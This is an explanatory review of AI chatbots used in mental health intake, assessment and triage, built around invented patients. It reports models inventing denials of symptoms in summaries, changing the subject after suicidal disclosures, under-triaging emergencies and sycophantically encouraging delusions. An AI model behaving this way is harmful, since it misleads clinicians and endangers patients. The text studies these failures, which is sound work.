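The text-based designs cannot observe the patient. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) note that a text interview leaves out appearance, facial expression, movement and the sound of the voice. Someone may type "fine" while pacing the room or after two minutes of silence. The PHQ-9 includes a question about restlessness and slowness, but people don't always judge their own accurately. How much this matters depends on the alternative. A clinician on the telephone, for example, can hear agitation but can't see it.

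### Limbic Access and Wysa

Limbic Access appears as a chatbot on a Talking Therapies service's website. It checks whether the person is eligible and collects the details needed for a referral. The person can then submit the referral and stop, or continue to the PHQ-9, the GAD-7, a questionnaire about work and social life, some screening questions and a description of the problem in their own words. About 97% of people continue. The software attaches the answers to the patient's record, with a report for the clinician. Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant collects similar information, flags people according to each service's criteria and offers mindfulness exercises during the process.

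*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of Limbic Access. It uses the records of 64,862 patients at nine services, all run by Everyturn Mental Health. A third of the patients had come through the chatbot, and the rest had come through web forms, the telephone, a GP or another primary care service.

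| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished | 58% | 27.4% |

These results would be remarkable for any treatment, let alone a referral form. But some of the authors developed and sell the product, and patients were not randomly assigned to a referral route. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for chatbot users having slightly milder problems, but they could not adjust for motivation and had no information on the age, sex or ethnicity of patients who did not use the chatbot.

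The recovery figures suggest that the two groups were different kinds of people. Some chatbot users skipped the clinical questions, so their clinicians learned nothing extra in advance. Yet 46.9% of those who finished treatment recovered, far above the 27.4% for other routes. This group has only 153 people, but better information cannot explain their advantage. In reply to such objections, Rollwage and colleagues cite another study, also by Limbic's researchers, in which whole services with the tool had better recovery rates than matched services without it. That is a better comparison, though a service that buys new software may be improving in other ways too.

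Some of the 12.7 minutes saved on each assessment came from scheduling. Everyturn used the chatbot's severity scores to decide how long an appointment to book, with shorter slots for milder cases. A service that books an hour for everyone is unlikely to see that part of the saving. For Wysa, NICE reports a saving of 16 to 21 minutes, but this figure comes from the company, with no comparison group. NICE considered the net saving from either tool uncertain.

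Clinical experts told NICE's committee that services would use the saved time for better conversations rather than shorter appointments, but at Everyturn the appointments got shorter. A manager can use the 12.7 minutes for extra capacity or for extra attention to the patient, but shouldn't count them as both. The software licence costs about as much as a few minutes of a clinician's time. NICE lists Limbic at £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, and Wysa at £1.39 to £3.90 plus £10,180 for setup.

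Rollwage and colleagues found no significant difference in how often treatment changed between chatbot users who answered the clinical questions and those who did not. If the questions had revealed problems that therapists miss, the first group should have needed fewer changes. The researchers point out that the group without clinical information was very small, and that this version of the chatbot asked mainly about depression, generalised anxiety and daily functioning. With Dawn, it would have collected the same two misleading scores as a clinician, but more efficiently.

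The case for Limbic Access is stronger on access to care. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), all of them at Limbic, compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used a web form. Between the three months before the launch and the three months after, referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and 6% at the others. Referrals rose by 31% among people from ethnic minorities, 30% among bisexual people and 235% among non-binary people. According to The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, the published version puts the increase at 29% for ethnic minorities and 179% for non-binary people. A percentage can change a lot when the starting number is small, so it would be better to leave the figure for non-binary people out of a business case.

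Habicht and colleagues also used a language-processing program to sort 42,332 comments from users. They concluded that minority patients particularly valued not having to talk to a human, and that the questions had helped them realise they needed treatment. However, the program was only moderately accurate at sorting comments. Some of the overall increase may also have occurred because the chatbot pops up on the website, while web forms can be hard to find, according to the company. A service could first move its form to the top of the page to see whether that has a similar effect.

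### Interviews by language models

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes PhippsBot, a text chatbot that Johns Hopkins is still developing. It would interview patients before their appointment and write a report for the psychiatrist. Jacob Taylor, a psychiatrist on the project, says intake interviews can take several hours, partly because the interviewer has to notice when an answer conflicts with something the patient said 15 minutes earlier. PhippsBot would take over some of that probing. It is not meant to give advice, make decisions or act as a therapist.

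Members of the same team tested a simpler interviewer in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians each had 20 minutes to interview a simulated patient by text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did ten interviews with the same patients, using about the same number of messages. The model brought out 88% of the relevant facts in the patients' histories, compared with 39% for the clinicians.

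The facts were background details, such as whether the patient lived alone, had children or used cannabis, so this may not be the result O3 hoped for. An interviewer that works through a list of questions will collect such details well, and a form would probably have collected them better. The clinicians spent more of their effort following up on answers. In one interview the simulated patient said it was tired of everything sometimes but wasn't going to do anything, and GPT-4o's next question was about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply stayed with the subject for six turns. In six of its ten interviews, the model received a disclosure of this kind and changed the subject without acknowledging it.

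*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) also found that general-purpose chatbots from May 2024 asked for more detail less often than therapists did. Given the same two scripted scenarios, therapists did so 6.6 times on average and chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists. These chatbots were not built for intake, and developers can train a model to ask more questions.

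In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a small Gemini model on interviews with simulated patients, who revealed important facts only if the interviewer built trust and asked about the right things. A second model graded each conversation, and the training reinforced whatever earned high grades. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 120 text interviews, half with the trained model and half with the original, and 15 other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview.

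The trained model got the higher rating in 76.7% of the pairs and improved most in taking a history. Its average for clinical skill was 3.04 out of 5, just above "satisfactory". In a separate set of simulated interviews, it left out at least one critical topic 60.6% of the time, down from 96.9% before training. This measure is strict because a single omission counts as a failure. No human took the same test, but given how much clinicians miss in routine interviews, some might not do any better.

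More thorough questioning also takes more effort from the patient. With psychiatrists playing the patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original. Someone whose depression makes it hard to concentrate may well quit partway through such a long conversation, even if psychiatrists taking part in a study will finish it.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested two AI interviewers with 101 adult volunteers in Iran, who were not patients. Each volunteer chatted in Persian with one of the two. The more elaborate interviewer kept private notes and could consult 60 sets of instructions written by experts. Psychologists rated it higher than the simpler one for rapport and flow but slightly lower for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). A pleasant interview is therefore not necessarily thorough, and clinics should not take patients' satisfaction as evidence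 that the questions were good.

The psychologists in that study read only the transcripts, so if the software never asked about a patient's panic attacks, no one could tell that it had missed them. Simulated patients avoid this problem because the researchers know in advance what the interview should find. *DIPSY* (2026), a new test of how well models elicit diagnostic information, includes 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. But none of these studies directly tested whether AI catches what therapists miss, by giving real patients an AI interview, a routine interview and a structured one and comparing the results.

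The best randomised evidence comes from outside mental health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients talked to a language model before seeing the specialist, who received the model's report. Consultations took 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot first and 4.41 minutes when they had not, and patients who had used it found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

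This shows that a language model can interview large numbers of ordinary patients and produce reports doctors find useful. But, as *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (2026) notes, the comparison group's reports contained only age and sex, so almost any history would have looked helpful beside them. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot to save the doctor a minute and a quarter. That may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital, but it does not show how a chatbot would affect a 45-minute mental health assessment.

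### What reaches the clinician

The clinician usually receives this information as a handover summary, which the tool writes from the patient's answers. An invented exchange shows how a reasonable interview can produce a bad summary.

A language model asks Dawn what has changed at work. She types that she has stopped going to meetings and eats lunch in her car. Asked why, she replies that everyone looks up when she comes in and her face goes red. The model then asks whether she still enjoys the things she used to. "Not really," she types, "I used to do a pub quiz but I don't go any more." It asks about sleep, appetite and thoughts of self-harm, thanks her and writes this:

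> A 34-year-old office worker has had low mood and poor sleep for two years. The patient has lost interest in social activities, withdrawn from colleagues and declined a promotion. The patient has no thoughts of self-harm and no alcohol or drug problems. The PHQ-9 score is 13 (moderate) and the GAD-7 score is 6 (mild).

The summary reads well and is mostly true, but it leaves out the blushing and the people looking up, which were the best clues to social anxiety. Without them, "lost interest" makes Dawn's avoidance look like a symptom of depression, when she would love to go to the quiz if nobody could see her. The line about alcohol is made up, because the model's questions didn't cover drinking. Dawn might drink two glasses of wine before any work event she can't get out of, but a clinician with 40 minutes and a summary that seems to cover alcohol would ask about something else.

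The selective presentation that worried NICE's experts could lead to a wrong diagnosis. If a model classifies a patient as depressed, its summary may leave out information that doesn't fit, and the clinician can't easily spot the omission because the summary doesn't show that anything is missing.

Models do invent answers like the one about alcohol. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unsupported answers on topics nobody had raised were about two and a half times as frequent per session in the model's interviews as in the clinicians'. All of these answers were negative, and nearly all were correct, because most people don't have most problems. This makes the habit harder to notice but no safer, since intake is partly meant to find the problems a patient does have.

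Schmidgall and colleagues had psychiatrists look for invented details, including claims in a summary that a patient had denied symptoms nobody had discussed. They found invented details in one of 60 interviews by the trained model (1.7%) and five of 60 by the original model (8.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. In the Chinese hospital trial, the chatbot's reports disagreed with the doctors' notes in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the report, but the doctor had written nothing to compare for about three in ten histories. These figures don't give an error rate for summaries of real psychiatric patients, so a buyer should ask the vendor for one.

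Tao and colleagues offer some reassurance that chatbot reports don't mislead clinicians. They could not tell from the notes whether a doctor had seen a report, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying it. By contrast, *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, a small trial in rheumatology, dermatology and orthopaedics, found the generated summary in every clinical note from the group with the software. This is unsurprising because the software was designed for copying, but an error in such a summary would enter the record under the doctor's name. Johns Hopkins already uses AI to transcribe appointments. Roy Adams, who has a grant to study the effects there, says "we just don't have an evidence base" for the belief that such tools improve care or leave it unchanged.

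One simple precaution is to mark each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or unassessed, as Mohammadi and colleagues' system did. "No alcohol problems" would then have had to appear as "unassessed". Another is to require that the clinician sees the patient's own words next to the summary. The best is to show the summary to the patient before sending it, which would have let Dawn correct both mistakes in about a minute.

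### Consent, privacy and people who stay away

An open conversation collects more information than a form does. People asked about their marriage may mention their spouse's drinking, though the spouse has not consented to sharing that information. Mohammadi and colleagues did not ask for names, but they withheld the conversations from their published data because such stories can identify people indirectly.

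When they registered, users of Limbic Access accepted a privacy policy that allowed their anonymised data to be used for audits and research. The NHS treats this kind of study as service evaluation, which needs no further consent or ethical approval. The arrangement is lawful and common, but people seeking help are unlikely to read a privacy policy closely. It would be fairer to ask for consent to care and research separately, and to tell people who will read the conversation, how long the company will keep it and whether the company will use it to train a model.

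In principle, people can also refuse the clinical questions. In a usability test of Limbic Access, 12 of 32 former patients said it had a lot of questions, and eight found them emotionally heavy. Such complaints were rare among real users. But those who skipped the questions waited 20.2 days for an assessment, compared with 15 days for those who answered, probably because the software let only those who answered book an appointment directly. This restriction lets the service ask about suicidal thoughts before it offers an appointment. Patients who would rather skip the questions for privacy should be told that they may wait about five days longer.

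Some people never complete a digital intake. NICE's reviewers and experts mentioned people without a smartphone or computer, people whose depression makes it hard to finish, and disabled people whose assistive equipment doesn't work with the software. People who live with a violent partner may avoid leaving a written record. A chatbot may also misunderstand someone writing in a second language. This problem can exist alongside the rise in referrals from ethnic minorities, because a tool can attract minority patients who speak fluent English while putting off their less fluent parents.

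The Limbic studies can't show how many people give up, because someone who abandons the chatbot halfway never becomes a referral. Partly for this reason, NICE asked for more data on completion rates. Its committee thought people were unlikely to be disadvantaged as long as services kept their other routes open. That is true only if the other routes are equally good. If chatbot users can book their own appointments while callers must wait for a call back, people who can't use the chatbot will be further back in the queue. A service could prevent this by letting its receptionists book from the same calendar.

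## Assessing the person's condition and spotting urgent risk

After collecting someone's answers, a service has to interpret them. N4, the engineering student in the Chinese interviews, called this assessing the person's overall condition. The phrase covers at least four outputs, and a tool that is good at one may be useless at another. A vendor who promises "accurate assessment" should therefore name the outputs it has tested.

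| Output | In Dawn's case | Evidence a buyer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom severity | Moderate depressive symptoms | Agreement with a recognised scale that people filled in separately |
| Likely diagnosis | Social anxiety disorder, with depression | Agreement with a structured interview by a trained clinician |
| Explanation of the difficulties | She avoids people because she fears their scrutiny, and the isolation has made her depressed | Agreement from the clinician and from Dawn, and treatment that works |
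| Immediate risk | Nothing that needs a call today | Agreement with clinicians' own ratings of urgency and, ideally, with what happened next |

### Two people who score 13

Marcus, another invented patient, is 29 and refers himself because his girlfriend insists. Like Dawn, he scores 13 on the PHQ-9.

| PHQ-9 item | Dawn | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | 0 |
| Low mood | 3 | 1 |
| Sleep | 3 | 3 |
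| Tiredness | 2 | 0 |
| Appetite | 0 | 2 |
| Feeling like a failure | 2 | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 3 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 3 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 |

Marcus has slept three hours a night for ten days and isn't tired. He forgets to eat, can't stay on one subject, and has put £14,000 on credit cards to import electric bikes. This is probably mania, the state of dangerously high mood and energy that occurs in bipolar disorder. Talking Therapies is not set up to treat it, and he needs to see a psychiatrist urgently. Software that only adds up the scores would offer him the same workbook it would offer Dawn.

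His individual answers contain a hint, since few people sleep that little without getting tired. But the hint is easy to miss because the PHQ-9 doesn't ask about high mood, spending or racing thoughts. If a doctor takes the score of 13 to mean depression and prescribes only an antidepressant, Marcus may get worse. A fixed form could catch the problem by also asking whether he has recently needed much less sleep than usual without feeling tired. A language model might ask that too, or it might ask how the bikes are selling.

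### Estimating severity from a conversation

Giving someone the PHQ-9 questionnaire is the easiest way to find out their score, but researchers also ask language models to estimate severity from interviews, and some report almost perfect results. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, explain why these results are misleading. They interviewed 110 people at a university twice. One interview went through the symptoms of depression in turn, and the other covered the person's life history, much as an ordinary intake interview would. Three models then estimated how many symptoms each person had reported in the symptom interview.

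GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with the true number at 0.90 when it read the symptom interview (1 would be perfect) and at 0.57 when it read the life history. The 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks, because the model was reading the answers it had to predict. When Li and colleagues compared both sets of estimates with scores from the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately, the correlations were similar, at 0.53 for the interview and 0.55 for the life history.

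The life-history result is the relevant one for an open-ended intake interview. By psychologists' standards, 0.57 is a strong correlation between two different methods. But that correlation is for the total, and the model was much worse at individual symptoms. It found only 40% of the symptoms people had, and nearly two-thirds of the symptoms it reported were wrong. Clinicians should therefore check every symptom that a model infers from a life story.

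*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) makes the related point that an estimate from an assessment interview largely duplicates a score the clinic already has. The estimate could still be useful when it differs from that score, for instance if someone scores 4 but writes that he hasn't left his bedroom since Sunday.

For other conditions, a clinic may not already have a score. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) tested a language model on real interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. The model's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human raters agree with each other. However, as with Dawn's drinking, the model tended to rate symptoms too low in open-ended interviews where nobody had mentioned them.

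Good average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy for any one person. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) created 880 AI raters from 11 freely downloadable models by varying the instructions, the answer format and the method of scoring. Each rater read the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared their ratings with the participants' own scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm.

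Lin used the AUC to measure how well each rater ranked people. The AUC is the probability that a rater gives a randomly chosen person above the PHQ-8 threshold of 10 a higher score than a randomly chosen person below it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. More than half of the raters reached at least 0.70, but two of these picked at random would still give opposite verdicts on 40% of the participants.

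A rater can rank people well but still flag too many or too few of them. Typical versions of two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80), so a vendor could truthfully advertise them as about equally accurate. But among 100 people, 30 of whom were above the threshold, the Qwen version would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and miss one.

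Trivial changes also affected who the models flagged. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. Running one of the models in compressed form with different software changed about a fifth of its decisions. A clinic should therefore treat a software update as a possible change in who gets help, even if the questions look the same.

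Lin also tried to fix this by resetting each rater's threshold with 40 people whose PHQ-8 scores were known. This raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement, to 20%. Most clinics could do the same. Commercial products may use stronger models than these, but larger models ranked people better without being any better at flagging the right number of people.

### Suggesting a diagnosis

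*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, on transcripts of interviews in which 555 adults talked about stressful experiences and how they had coped. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms. The models answered yes or no for each disorder, and the study compared their answers with a good reference standard, the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview that each participant completed with a trained clinician.

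Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%. The top figure sounds respectable until one compares it with a program that answers "no" every time.

| Disorder | Share of people who had it | Accuracy of the best model | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85.4% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 22.5% | 81% | 77.5% |
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73.0% |
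| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 65% | 48.3% |

For anxiety disorders, the best model was slightly less accurate than the program that never identifies anyone as ill. The models still have some value because they identified some of the people who were ill, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many they missed. The task was also hard because the models could not ask questions.

Zhu and colleagues examined the explanations GPT-4.1 Mini gave when it missed a case. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress, the explanations often listed plenty of symptoms. In the anxiety cases, they also tended to mention that the person was coping, working or had support. This matters for people like Dawn, who has kept her job for two years by arranging her life around her fear and could easily sound as if she is managing. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its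 answer, but the pattern is worth checking for in any tool.

Most researchers who let the model conduct the interview have used simulated patients or actors:

| Study | Who was interviewed | Source of the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DIPSY* | 345 simulated patients | The disorder written into each patient's profile | Correct diagnosis in 41% to 77% of interviews, depending on the model |
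| Mohammadi and colleagues | 81 simulated patients based on real health records | The psychiatrist's diagnosis in the record | Exact diagnosis at the top of the list in 60.5% of cases, against 51.9% for a simpler system |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Psychiatrists playing patients in 60 scenarios | Ratings by other psychiatrists | Appropriate list of possible diagnoses in 68.3% of interviews, against 33.3% before training |

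In *DIPSY*, Claude Sonnet 5 was right about three-quarters of the time, while Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, was right less than half the time. But even the better models collected only about 70% of the evidence their diagnosis formally required. In Dawn's case, a model might correctly suggest social anxiety without finding out how long she has had it or whether it disrupts her life, so the clinician would have to go back and ask. The simulated patients were also simpler than real ones, because each had a single target disorder, whereas Dawn has two.

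A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee good advice either. Psychiatrists judged the trained Google model's treatment recommendations comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of interviews. This is a good reason to use a tool to suggest possible diagnoses but not treatments.

Sometimes it is too early to name a disorder, and Mohammadi and colleagues' system can decline to do so. When it does name one, it lists the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence. A clinician can do much more with "possible social anxiety, not asked about alcohol" than with a label and a percentage. In interviews with human volunteers, the system agreed with psychologists in 79.6% of cases on whether to name any disorder, compared with 65.4% for the simpler system.

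Psychiatrists don't always agree with each other, which limits how accurate any tool can be. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests whether models can judge when to diagnose, ask for more information or hold back. Two psychiatrists independently labelled the clinical notes used in the test, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The two psychiatrists agreed well on depressive disorders but less well on vaguer categories such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, so a vendor's accuracy figure for such a category depends partly on whose opinion counted as correct.

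Comparisons with humans are rarer. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, the strongest specialised medical model scored on average 27 percentage points below medical trainees and 37 points below experienced clinicians on objective measures of competence. Yet the best of the 12 models was rated higher than the experienced clinicians for expressing empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and for choosing appropriate treatment. Patients notice warmth more easily than diagnostic skill, so they may well trust a chatbot's assessment more than they should.

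### Explaining the person's difficulties

Clinicians use the term "formulation" for an explanation of how someone's problems arose and what keeps them going. A formulation is probably closest to what people mean by their overall condition, and it often determines the treatment. If Dawn is depressed because fear has cut her off from other people, a therapist would start with the fear. If she became depressed first and then lost the energy to see anyone, the workbook about her mood might be a reasonable place to start.

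A language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of either account, so its explanations are hard to judge. None of the tests above checks whether a model's account of a person's life is true, and no questionnaire score could show this. The practical safeguard is to present the explanation to the patient as a guess, preferably with an alternative, and ask what is wrong with it. Dawn would know straight away that the fear came first, because she was afraid of the school canteen twenty years before she was depressed.

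### Judging urgency

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the best-known test of AI triage, which has little to do with mental health. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties and presented each in 16 versions to ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. The announcement does not identify the underlying model.

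*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this result rests on just four scenarios, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of its 64 answers to these scenarios, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original 60 scenarios to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same four emergencies, the models under-triaged in 17% of answers.

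That figure depended heavily on the format. When the scenarios used a patient's wording, under-triage rose to 50% if the models could answer freely, but was 21% if they had to answer the same messages with a single letter. The free-text answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared, but the scoring counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". Most of the free-text answers across all 60 scenarios were conditional in this way, and about a third asked the patient a question, which nobody answered. A buyer who sees an under-triage rate should ask to read some of the answers behind it.

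The mental health results from the ChatGPT Health test are more worrying. The product was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but its alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the newer models, not ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed this problem.

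Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, entirely psychiatric test in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They used 112 simulated cases, including suicidality and eating disorders, at four levels of urgency. Each chatbot received each case as one long message with all the relevant facts, then chose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

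The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They did far worse in the middle of the scale, correctly classifying only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, which is worse than random guessing. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Clinicians who rated the same cases also found the middle levels hardest, and two clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time, so some of the answers counted as wrong are matters of opinion.

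In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often mentioned severe deterioration but justified a lower rating by saying the person wasn't suicidal or violent. Marcus is neither, but he could still lose his savings or drive at 100 miles an hour before the weekend. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of these answers, so their stated confidence didn't help identify the mistakes.

Newer chatbots were not consistently better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but slightly worse at recognising emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about five points less accurate overall than Claude Sonnet 4, but somewhat better at recognising emergencies. A clinic therefore has to check each version rather than assume an upgrade is safer. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot, though Microsoft's own was not among the 15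 tested.

Real patients rarely begin with a complete, well-organised account of their condition. Schmidgall and colleagues tested the harder task, in which the model has to ask questions to uncover risk. They wrote 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The trained model under-triaged 12.9% of them, compared with 30.5% for the original model. In many failures, the model didn't ask a necessary question, which a filter that scans its replies for harmful text can't detect. The rate may well be lower for ordinary patients, since these cases were deliberately difficult.

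An AI may also encourage someone like Marcus, who would be delighted to talk about his bikes. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested models that included GPT-4o as therapists and found that they sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because they tend to agree with users. Larger and newer models did it too. The models date from April 2025 or earlier and the task was therapy, but an intake tool that congratulated Marcus on his business would miss the most important sign that he may be unwell.

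All of these tests compare models' judgments about invented cases with clinicians' opinions. They can show that a tool's judgments match professionals' views of who sounds urgent, but not that it identifies the people who later come to harm. Showing that would require following a large number of real patients.

### Same symptoms, different advice

A tool can be accurate on average and still work less well for some groups than others. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, all five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. LLaMA 3 correctly classified 89% of the men and 72% of the women. This gap doesn't prove bias, because a model that usually predicts no depression would be right about men more often if fewer of them were depressed. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the extra mistakes about women were missed cases or false alarms.

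Differences by ethnicity depended on the model. For anxiety disorders, DeepSeek was correct for 63% of white participants and 48% of other participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini was correct for 71% of both groups. A service could reduce such a gap by choosing a different model. But more than three-quarters of the participants were white, and the researchers had to combine all other ethnic groups, so the results might hide a problem that affects only one of those groups.

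Errors of this kind can also distort a service's statistics. In Lin's interviews, men and women reported similar levels of depression, but 14% of the AI raters produced a statistically significant gender difference. A manager might move staff between clinics because of a pattern the software created.

Researchers can test whether a model reacts to a patient's identity by presenting the same case twice and changing only that detail. The ChatGPT Health scenarios used this approach, with 16 versions of each case that varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models every version of two of the emergencies, an asthma case and a diabetes case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of the 16 asthma versions and nine of the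 16 diabetes versions, although the symptoms in each case never changed.

Claude's answers varied especially when someone in the scenario had played down the problem. This suggests that other people's remarks can easily sway the model, which doesn't establish prejudice but could still lead to unequal care. A patient whose family thinks depression is laziness will probably repeat some of their remarks, and a tool that takes those remarks at face value would put her lower in the queue than someone with a sympathetic family.

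Neither test varied the patient's sexuality, but a clinic could do this itself in an afternoon. It could take Dawn's answers and change "my boyfriend" to "my girlfriend", her office job to night shifts as a cleaner, or her surname to a Nigerian one. It could also add an old diagnosis of schizophrenia, since Moore and colleagues found that models' responses show stigma towards people with mental health conditions. The diagnosis might justify different advice, but the surname and the girlfriend should make no difference. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the clinic should run each version several times before drawing conclusions.

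### What a cautious setting costs

A more cautious setting misses fewer urgent cases but takes more staff time. In an invented example, 10,000 people refer themselves in a year, 300 of them urgently need help, and a clinician spends 15 minutes on each flag.

| | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 97%, specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases found | 270 | 291 |
| Urgent cases missed | 30 | 9 |
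| False alarms | 970 | 2,910 |
| Flags to review | 1,240 | 3,201 |
| Share of flags that are urgent | 22% | 9% |
| Staff time for reviews | 310 hours | about 800 hours |

The cautious setting finds 21 more people and takes about 490 more hours, or 23 hours for each of them. Some of those 21 might otherwise die. But the time has to be taken from other work, and 490 hours is enough for about 650 assessments of 45 minutes each. If those assessments happen later, some of the people waiting for them will get worse.

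The 97% is also likely to shrink in practice. When only one flag in eleven is real, reviewers will start to skim, and a flag that a tired clinician closes after 30 seconds is little better than no flag. With the other setting, roughly one flag in five is real, so reviewers can more easily take each one seriously. Which setting saves more people therefore depends partly on how many reviewers a service can afford.

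A service should choose its own balance between missed emergencies and false alarms rather than accept the vendor's default. In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency more. However, the researchers improved accuracy without missing more emergencies by adjusting how they converted each chatbot's answers into urgency levels. A service may therefore be able to remove some false alarms before further reductions cause it to miss more emergencies.

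Whichever setting is used, someone still has to read the unflagged referrals, though they can deal with the flagged ones first. With the first setting, 30 of the 8,760 people without a flag are urgent cases, or about one in 290.

### After a flag

In Mohammadi and colleagues' system, signs of self-harm, danger to others or a medical emergency stop the interview. The participant sees a fixed message about where to get help, and the system flags the conversation for human review. This is much better than changing the subject, as GPT-4o did in the Johns Hopkins test. But it ends the conversation just after the patient has typed something very hard to say, and the flag helps only if someone at the clinic acts on it.

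Each flag should go to a named clinician on a rota who has the authority to bring an appointment forward or call an ambulance. A shared inbox is a poor substitute because everyone can assume that someone else has read the flag. An administrator can pass a flag on but shouldn't be able to close it. The clinician should see the patient's own words, because she can't judge how soon to call from a summary that reads "risk identified". She should also have a phone number and, if possible, an address.

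Deadlines should match the level of urgency. On the scale that Weilnhammer and colleagues used, emergencies need immediate assessment and urgent cases need it within 24 to 48 hours. For an emergency flag, a call within minutes is reasonable, and a service that can't promise this should tell the patient so on the screen. Staff also need to know what to do if the patient doesn't answer. They might try again within the hour, then ring an emergency contact or the GP, and ask the emergency services to visit if the danger seems immediate. The service should decide all this before launch so that a busy clinician doesn't have to improvise.

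The first setting in the invented example produces about 24 flags a week and the second about 62. Many will arrive when the clinic is closed, since a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week. If someone is flagged as urgent at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before staff return.

The safest solution is a clinician on call or a written agreement with a local crisis team that accepts flags directly. If a service has neither, people who type that they want to die may reasonably believe that somebody has read it and wait for a call instead of seeking help. The screen must at least tell them that nobody will read their answers until Monday at nine, and it should show a number they can ring now. In England they can call NHS 111 at any hour and choose the mental health option, and in the United States they can call or text 988.

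The tool should also alert staff as soon as a person gives an answer that suggests urgent risk. Someone who reports a suicide plan on the third page and then closes the browser has still told the service about it, but staff will not know if the software sends nothing until the form is complete. The tool should therefore ask for a phone number at the beginning, and explain why, so that staff can follow up.

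### "Not for emergencies"

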